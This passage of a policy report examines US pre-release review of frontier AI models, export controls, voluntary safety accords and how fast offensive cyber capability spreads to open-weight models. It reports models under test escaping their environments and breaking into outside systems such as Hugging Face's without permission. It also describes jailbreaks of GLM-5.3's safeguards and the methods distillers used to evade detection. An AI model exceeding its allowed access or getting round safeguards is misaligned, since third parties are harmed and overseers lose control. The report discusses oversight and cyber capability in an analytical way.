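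The government's first major intervention came after a release. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the public lost access to Fable. Amazon had apparently prompted the controls by reporting a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The decision did not follow a formal test or an agreed threshold. Anthropic restored the models after working with the government to strengthen their security.

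The government got involved earlier with the next model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had shown officials the model and its launch plans, and had intended to release it to everyone. At the government's request, it instead began a limited preview on 26 June for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) wrote that officials would approve access customer by customer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the arrangement as "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

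This was close to the procedure in section 3, with government access first and then a group of partners known to officials, although the framework was still more than a month from completion. Forlini describes a third case, in which Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber before release. She mentions no delay.

It is harder to tell what has happened under the finished framework, since most of what outsiders know about earlier reviews came from companies' own announcements. Anthropic itself chose a longer delay in November. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company held back a new model because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough for a model that capable. The delay was planned to last six weeks, about three times as long as GPT-5.6's,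 and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. A developer that takes its own tests seriously may therefore wait longer than the government has asked anyone to, but its competitors are not required to do the same.

### Who does the reviewing

CAISI's position has become less certain since the summer. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Also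 in October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government.

In November, an Associated Press investigation raised concerns about the centre's independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the same investigation, adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

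Closer ties to the White House might make reviews faster, which would help defenders who are waiting for a model. But they also put the testers closer to officials who may have reasons unrelated to the tests to help or hinder a company. Publishing the results would let outsiders check whether a delay was based on them. AISI's reports on its cyber ranges show that a government body can publish a lot about a model's hacking ability without giving attackers instructions.

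### Licensing in practice

Critics on the left and right have concluded that the voluntary system is really a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, even though no single step does. The government has removed one company's models from the market, and it asked another company to limit a launch before permitting the full release, all under standards it keeps secret. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes a similar argument. Its author had called the order an involuntary approval system when Trump signed it, and took the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

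The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it objects to one person having that power without rules. It warns that officials could, for instance, secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, or delay a company's release while letting a competitor go ahead. It offers no evidence that either has happened. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

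Just Security, a law and policy site, counters that the order uses the word "voluntary" in both of its key provisions and explicitly creates no licence. It argues that an administration could not lawfully require one without a new law or existing statutory authority, and that the order invokes no such authority. If officials tried to require permits anyway, it says, the courts would quickly stop them.

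That is a strong argument about the order, but it doesn't cover everything the government did in June. Commerce used export controls, a separate power, to deal with Anthropic. OpenAI, which had just seen what happened to Anthropic, agreed to limit its launch without a formal command. A request in those circumstances can work much like a command, but it gives a court nothing to review.

Calling the whole system licensing still goes too far, because a licence is normally something a company must have before it can act, and no American developer needs one to release a model. The clearest case of permission before release is GPT-5.6, which was delayed by less than two weeks. Google's case shows only that the company gave the government access. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the government can delay a leading closed model when it wants to, and that developers know this. Transformer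 calls the result "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and can come after release. Under a proper licensing system, a company would at least know what standard it had to meet and how to appeal.

This informal power has limits that matter as hacking capability spreads. It works on companies that keep their models behind their own services and want to stay on good terms with Washington. The framework does not ask for access to open models at all, and a developer in China has no comparable reason to comply with a White House request.

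### What a review before release misses

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that OpenAI was evaluating the models' hacking ability at the time. It had lowered their safeguards for the test but had not meant them to attack anyone outside the company. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

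OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security failure. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to models that turned to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks, and said that a model meant only for internal research was the main cause. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and escaping their test environments.

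A review tied to release would probably have missed the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI was not preparing to release it. The order lets a developer ask about a model still in development, but it links government access to a planned release. Two weeks after the disclosure, officials were still encouraging companies to submit models nearly ready for the public. Reviewing a finished model gives a better idea of what customers will be able to do with it, but by then the company's staff may have been testing and using it for months.

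The order's benchmark is also limited because it is meant to measure how well a model can hack, whereas the Hugging Face incident depended on how securely OpenAI had isolated its tests and how its staff responded to warnings. To learn what a model can do without its safeguards, government testers have to remove some of them and let it try to hack, which creates a similar hazard. Secure storage and access logs should help keep people from stealing or misusing the model, but testers also have to stop the model itself from reaching outside systems.

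Other dangers appear only after release. The jailbreak that apparently led to the June export controls involved a model already in public use. A single review can miss safeguard weaknesses that users find later, and its measurements can go out of date when the developer updates the model, as AISI's first results for Mythos Preview did.

The Hugging Face case was one of several. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' systems from test environments without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with Trump that covers more of a model's development and use. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for controls during both training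 and deployment, including measures to stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways. Under the accord, an internal team and an independent outside auditor should check those controls, and a committee of the company's board should oversee the work.

The accord addresses the right period, but it is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The accord also relies on outside auditors, whereas section 3 relies on the government, so officials may learn of a problem only if a company or its auditor tells them.

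Anthropic has since gone further on its own. CyberScoop reports that the company has given outside evaluators, including the research group METR, access to its models similar to what employees have. It also limited its staff's use of a new model while it improved monitoring, and plans to try waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones. Amodei wants Congress to consider giving CAISI the power to decide when developers should pause training. That would let the government step in long before a release, and would make CAISI a regulator, whereas its testing now depends on companies' consent.

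## What keeps developers cooperating

No US law requires a developer to show the government a model before releasing it, and most of the arrangements described so far would end if companies stopped cooperating. Cooperating can delay a launch by weeks and gives outsiders a close look at an unfinished product. Companies accept this partly because they want government business, a good reputation and a say in future rules. They also fear lawsuits, and they have seen the government take a product off the market without a new law. Most of these motives are much weaker for a developer that gives its weights away or works outside the United States.

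### Contracts, reputation and influence

President Trump's June order aims to get covered frontier models to public bodies and small operators, so a developer that cooperates with the review is well placed to supply them. There is little direct evidence that any company joined the review for this reason, although WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will ask how the Department of War's relationships with frontier developers have affected what it buys.

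The US government cannot use contracts to influence developers that sell it nothing, including Chinese ones. An American open-weight developer may want government business too, but agencies can download its model and run it without paying, so less money depends on good relations with the government.

Reputation gives a wider group of developers a reason to cooperate. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in its analysis of the order, thinks companies that sit out may face informal pressure and reputational risk, particularly once their competitors take part. The leading labs also need to keep investors' confidence. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the labs commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. It also describes developers' warnings about dangerous models as part of the publicity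 that helps them raise money. If this is right, holding a model back can improve a company's image even as it reduces sales.

Bad publicity can also hurt an open-weight developer, wherever it is based. But many of its users chose the model because they can run and change it freely, and they may switch to another if the developer adds restrictions.

Companies that cooperate early may also shape later rules. The September accord includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If a company helps decide what a safety audit covers in 2027, its own practice could later become law.

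That motive works only for companies that officials consult, and officials left out most open-source developers when previewing the review framework. The framework exempts open models, so their developers may prefer not to draw attention to themselves. Ropes & Gray points out that a foreign developer could raise security concerns in its own country by handing a model to an American signals-intelligence agency for a classified test.

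### Fear of liability

Lawsuits are a growing risk for developers whose models act on their own. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face intrusion. The plaintiffs allege that the breach violated California's computer-fraud law and that the models' autonomy is not a defense for OpenAI. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply.

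Voluntary measures can help a company in such a case. Ropes & Gray observes that when much of an industry joins a voluntary framework, the framework tends to become a standard of care, the level of caution that a court expects from a responsible company. A developer that let outsiders test its model could then show that it met the standard, and any developer that refused would have to explain its refusal.

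Cooperation also creates legal risks. If a developer gives the government's clearinghouse information about vulnerabilities, a litigant may later subpoena that information, although a 2015 law on sharing security information may offer some protection. The law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less than it intends to do.

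Liability would be hard to apply to a developer that publishes its weights. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was running the models itself. But if a criminal downloads a model, strips out its refusals and attacks a hospital, the hospital would have to show that the developer was responsible for what a stranger did with a modified copy. A developer abroad would be even harder to hold liable if it had no staff or assets in the country where the victim sues. Private parties can still sue a developer that has no government contracts.

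### The June export directive

The threat of compulsion became real on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person. The requirement applied to foreign nationals living in the United States and, Fortune (2026) reported, to Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

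The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require a licence from a particular company without first setting a general rule. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes the letter as secret and issued without warning. It also notes that the law is unsettled on whether a provider "exports" anything when someone abroad prompts a model and gets a reply. Export controls had previously applied to chips and model weights. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, this was the first time a government had enforced them against access to a running model.

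The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Apart from them, only approved American institutions could have access to the model. On 1 July, after 19 days, Anthropic restored international access to Fable 5 with tighter safeguards.

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without notice or contractual remedy. Some companies had built them into their daily operations, and their work stopped partway through. Their continuity plans had not prepared them for this, because such plans usually assume that a supplier has failed and can repair the service. Anthropic's systems were working, but the company was legally unable to provide them. The allies got no exemption at first, and the department had published no criteria that would have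 let them predict the decision. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

Defensemirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the order a possible "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5. According to the report, the company still thought the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute.

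Developers could conclude from the episode that cooperation won't protect them, since Anthropic had let the government test its models since 2024 and had voluntarily withheld Mythos Preview. They could also conclude that cooperation helps, since Anthropic got its models back by working with officials. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI agreed to limit its own launch when the government asked, so the threat seems to have made companies more cooperative in the short run. The threat also works on a company with no government contracts, because the department acts through the company's foreign users.

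A letter imposing a licence requirement works much less well on open weights. An American developer might hesitate to publish a model if it expected such a letter, but after publication the requirement cannot bring back the copies. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with the 1990s, when the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed because people could copy the software and publish the underlying ideas. The Biden administration wrote the first export controls on model weights in January 2025 and covered only closed ones. The Trump administration rescinded that rule four months later. A Chinese developer serving its own model from its own computers is even harder to reach with such a letter.

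Using the threat may also weaken it. Woodward and Rogoyski point to Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built because Washington might deny it access to GPS. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller powers negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a hedge. This advice is sensible for a government that lost its tools in June, but following it increases demand for models that no developer or government can withdraw, and leaves fewer foreign customers for the companies that Washington can still influence. Open-weight models are also an imperfect hedge, because Beijing could restrict future Chinese models.

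### The request to pause cryptography research

The next dispute was over research. While testing unreleased models during 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both reported them to the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had been discussing their progress with officials since the summer. The two companies had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

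The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei writes that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the results, and that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. The NSA has since disputed accounts of such a request, as Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

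Three days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had responded in a joint public statement (Anthropic, 2026), saying they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, after previously expecting this to take several more years. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to resist quantum computers and does not share the weaknesses.

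The companies did not announce a pause in the statement. They argued that testing their models' cryptographic ability before release gives defenders time to act, and noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer.

Goldwasser had published her objection, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), the day before. She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to assess it and respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it, and she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or "a handful of AI laboratories". If two American companies stop looking, an adversary can carry on. Goldwasser co-founded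 a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

The companies' own account supports her. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third with a comparable model could probably do the same. But this does not show how long a developer without a comparable model would need, and a pause could be worthwhile if it gave banks and governments another year to replace their encryption. A pause would also leave less for a spy to steal. The case for pausing therefore depends on how far behind the other developers are and whether anyone uses the extra time.

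The two companies accepted, at least in public, the government's request for secrecy, the part that demanded least of them. Keeping a dangerous method secret also keeps it from competitors, whereas a halt would have meant giving up research. The government could make the request only because the companies had told it about the discoveries. An open-weight developer or a foreign laboratory that found the same weaknesses might never report them to the NSA.

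VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which the article does not name, and compares the NSA's involvement to "a secret regulatory regime". If this is accurate, the government has more influence over closed American developers than the cases of Fable and GPT-5.6 showed.

### The promise to hire auditors

On 3 December, the six companies in the September accord (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) agreed on the first dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim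 to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

A company that misses the December deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The task force that oversees the accord has no statutory authority, as *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes. In October the task force told the labs to report incidents and warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but it would need other agencies to act on that warning. A company can also meet the deadline without learning much, because the commitments set no date for an auditor to finish any work.

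The consequences of a missed deadline would more likely come from Congress or private lawsuits. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and WilmerHale expects hearings, document requests and subpoenas about how developers test and monitor their models. A named company that failed to hire an auditor by a published date would be an easy target. Plaintiffs might also cite the broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

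In principle, an audit suits open-weight developers better than most voluntary measures do, because an auditor can check how a company trains and tests a model before anyone downloads it. Meta, an early leader in releasing open weights, signed the accord. But all the signatories are American, so the accord doesn't cover the Chinese companies that now lead in open-weight models.

### When a competitor releases first

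Even a company that wants to cooperate has to consider its competitors. Woodward and Rogoyski recall an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, which argued that no leading lab had a "moat", a lasting advantage that others could not copy. If the memo was right, a lab can lose its lead at any time, so each has a strong reason to release its best model while it is still the best.

A developer with a short lead could lose most of it during a 30-day government review. GPT-5.5, for example, caught up with Mythos Preview on one of AISI's ranges in about a month. Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the terms closely before opting in, because the review raises competitive and intellectual-property concerns.

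The pressure is weaker when every serious competitor accepts the same delay. This is one advantage of including the leading American labs in the same arrangements, and it helps explain why a company might want the government to impose a rule on everyone. A shared delay doesn't help a company that goes further alone, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay in November.

No developer seems to have publicly left one of these arrangements because a competitor released first. A company under pressure may instead stay in and do the work less thoroughly. Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives pushed for faster model testing and that the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks. Outsiders can find it hard to tell hurried testing from careful testing, particularly when the developer shares few results. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's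 Berkman Klein Center, argues that safer decisions will require both stronger legal liability and a change in "the race dynamics".

A release by a developer outside the arrangements would test them more severely. If another closed lab launches first, its safeguards still limit what attackers can do, but attackers can freely use a comparable model whose weights are published. A company that continues to hold back then loses sales and keeps its own model from defenders. It might still wait to fix its safeguards or avoid a dispute with the US government, but it could no longer justify the delay by arguing that attackers lacked the capability.

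## How the capability spreads and how fast

How long a developer can limit a capability's spread by holding back a powerful model depends on how soon others release a similar one. In 2026, that delay depended mostly on a few Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. Their best models performed about as well as closed models four to seven months older. Attackers can get a comparable model if another developer builds one independently, publishes its weights, or trains one on a closed model's answers. Someone could also steal the closed model's weights. As running costs fall, more people can afford to use the available models.

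### Independent progress

To build a model with this capability, a developer needs enough chips, data and skilled staff to train a leading general-purpose model. The developer does not have to set out to build a hacking tool, because a model's hacking ability comes largely with its skill at programming.

OpenAI reached the level of Mythos Preview, or close to it, within weeks. On 30 April 2026, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed its cyber range "The Last Ones" in two of ten runs, compared with three for Mythos Preview. AISI later raised GPT-5.5's count to three. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) observed that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. OpenAI could not have trained such a model in response to Anthropic's announcement in three weeks, so it must already have been close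 when the announcement came.

Other models later completed the range. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had done so, the best of them in six or seven out of ten runs.

Test results document this route well, but they do not show how each developer reached the capability. A frontier developer can do little to slow the spread by this route. Keeping training methods secret may delay a competitor somewhat, but withholding the finished model does not stop the competitor's own work. Announcing the model may even help competitors by showing them what is achievable.

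### Published weights

Just one capable developer has to publish its model's weights for hacking capability to spread. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, released Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. So attackers had a stronger open model to try every month or two.

Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class and reduced its offensive ability before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, 3 trillion parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer, so most users would have to rent servers or pay a hosting company to run the model. That may discourage an amateur, but probably not an organised criminal group.

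*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis that Anthropic published, found that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but other testers also found the model unusually capable. CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. The security research firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

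An American developer can keep its own weights private, but it cannot stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing theirs. It may have more influence over how quickly those companies can build their next models, because some of the companies appear to be learning from its models.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Someone who wants to distill a competitor's model has to send it a very large number of requests, save the answers and train on them. They need access to the model's service but not to its weights.

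In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation attacks on Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions had barred the laboratories from using Claude.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic originally accused. It alleges that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. It says the companies avoided detection by buying access through a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also spread requests across several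 cloud providers, switching automatically when one blocked them, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

The evidence that distillation happened is fairly strong, since the companies whose models were copied can see the traffic, but the evidence on how much it improved the copies is much weaker. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure its role in China's wider AI sector. Parts of the advisory are also unclear. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions.

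The accusation about Kimi K3 raises a similar question of timing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The agencies later repeated the charge. But Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it three days later because of the export directive, and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before the launch. Either a short period of copying late in training was enough to help, or Fable 5 contributed less than the accusation suggests.

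Distillation may also transfer hacking skill less well than other skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as one possible explanation for K3's weak results on exploits despite its strong general scores. Fable's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so a dataset built from its answers would contain few examples of exploit development. Neither AISI nor CAISI has endorsed that explanation, and K3 might have done poorly because exploits are hard. If The Decoder is right, the safeguards Anthropic designed to stop hackers also slow the copying of the most dangerous skills.

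A frontier developer has more control over distillation than over most other routes. The three agencies advise American companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, share intelligence with each other about suspicious accounts, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altered answers could harm honest customers whom the developer has wrongly flagged. Restricting access also helps. In April and May, only Anthropic's partners could have collected Mythos Preview's answers, whereas anyone who got past the regional restrictions could use Fable 5.

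### Theft of weights

A thief who copied a closed model's weights would have the model itself, with no lag. The thief would have to break into the developer's systems or recruit an insider, move a very large set of files out unnoticed, and find enough computing power to run the model. The stolen copy would lack the safeguards built into the developer's service.

Public information doesn't reliably show how often models are stolen. A victim might not notice the theft or might prefer not to disclose it, and a state that stole a model would have good reasons to use it quietly. The lag estimates below measure when a level of ability becomes openly available, so they exclude stolen copies that are kept private. A capable intelligence service could have that ability sooner.

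Frontier developers can also do more to block this route than any other, because the weights are on their own computers. OpenAI and Anthropic said in December that they had tightened security around their most capable models after finding weaknesses in widely used cryptography. But strong security does not delay a competitor that trains its own model.

### Falling running costs

In its July study of open-weight models, AISI compared prices as well as ability. A run of 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones" cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimated that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The difference was similar on narrow tasks that both models in a comparison solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

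These amounts use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so an attacker's costs might differ. V4-Pro also performed much worse on the range than the closed models that cost more, and its price advantage is smaller against a closed model of similar ability. When CAISI compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, V4-Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

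Low prices matter partly because they let an attacker afford repeated attempts. A model that completes an attack in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if the attempts are independent. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports the cost of a more realistic attack. Using about $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack Mozilla's Firefox browser from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The attack could have stolen files and passwords from someone who merely loaded a web page. The researchers got working exploits for six recent releases.

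Closed models have also become much cheaper since April. A frontier developer could keep its prices high, but that would hurt defenders and would not affect what Z.ai or DeepSeek charges. For a serious attacker, paying to run a model is now a minor obstacle compared with getting access to a good one.

### AISI's July estimate

AISI estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding a closed model that scores about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their release dates. In July it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks and ten runs on "The Last Ones".

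On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI got the same matches when it repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each instead of the usual 2.5 million, so the usual token limit does not seem to explain the result.

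The open models did worse on the range. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the strongest closed model at hacking even in its own time. Other ranges gave broadly similar results.

Together, these comparisons gave the estimate of four to seven months. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. The lag seems to have shortened, but the July models matched closed models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the jump those two had made in April.

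### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 a week after its launch, before Moonshot had published the weights. In this early test, K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder gives the average for the leading American models as 76.2%. Those models reached the benchmark's top level, running their own code, on an average of 20 of its 41 flaws, while K3 did not reach it on any.

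K3 came closer to the best American models on the range. It completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs, while they completed it in six or seven. On average, it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the American models. Based on that one complete run, the two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. AISI had said the same about Mythos Preview three months earlier.

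Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model was about as capable as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than "The Last Ones". It was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

The first test range described in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) is "Doing Life", a small company network that follows basic security guidance and has antivirus software on every machine. The attack starts inside the network and takes 23 steps. K3.1 Pro completed it in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two. On average, K3.1 Pro reached step 20 and Mythos 5 reached step 19.

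In a harder version, the model starts outside with no passwords and has to break in through a vulnerable website. K3.1 Pro completed that attack once in ten runs. Mythos 5 never completed it, though it got as far as step 21 and its average was comparable. On "Zero Energy", the range with no planted route in, both models failed all 12 attempts.

AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test. It used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot provides it, and the model refused nothing. Each successful run cost about $42. An attacker also pays for failed runs. If those cost about the same, one success would cost about $140 on the first range and $420 on the second, which a criminal could easily afford.

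These comparisons rest on few runs. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so one model could still be noticeably better than the other. The December result shows that open models have caught up with June's closed models at moving through a simulated network. AISI did not test exploit development, where K3 had been furthest behind, so open models may still be worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting a browser.

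### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag the frontier range from two to eight months. In May, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including hacking, and put it level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the best American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only about two months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks to place GLM-5.3 level with the frontier as of October.

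| Open-weight model | Tester | What it tested | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months |
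| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Three new cyber ranges | About 4.5 months |

Easy tests make the lag look short. On three mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's set, V4-Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, leaving almost no room for a difference to show. But on CAISI's hard hacking challenges, V4-Pro scored an estimated 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests, so two of CAISI's nine benchmarks use non-public questions.

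Different hacking skills also spread at different speeds. Open models do best on short, separate tasks and worse on long attacks, where a model has to keep track of a plan as well as know the techniques. In July they were furthest behind on exploits. The lag may be shortest in finding vulnerabilities, since even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased in April. Nobody has measured this lag properly, because every benchmark for finding flaws in source code was already too easy for the leading models, as Epoch AI noted in June.

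Hacking ability as a whole seems to spread more slowly than general ability. In May, Epoch AI found that since January, open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its general index. On its hacking index, the gap was six to seven months in October. The larger gap for hacking fits The Decoder's idea about distillation, but the two estimates cover different periods and models.

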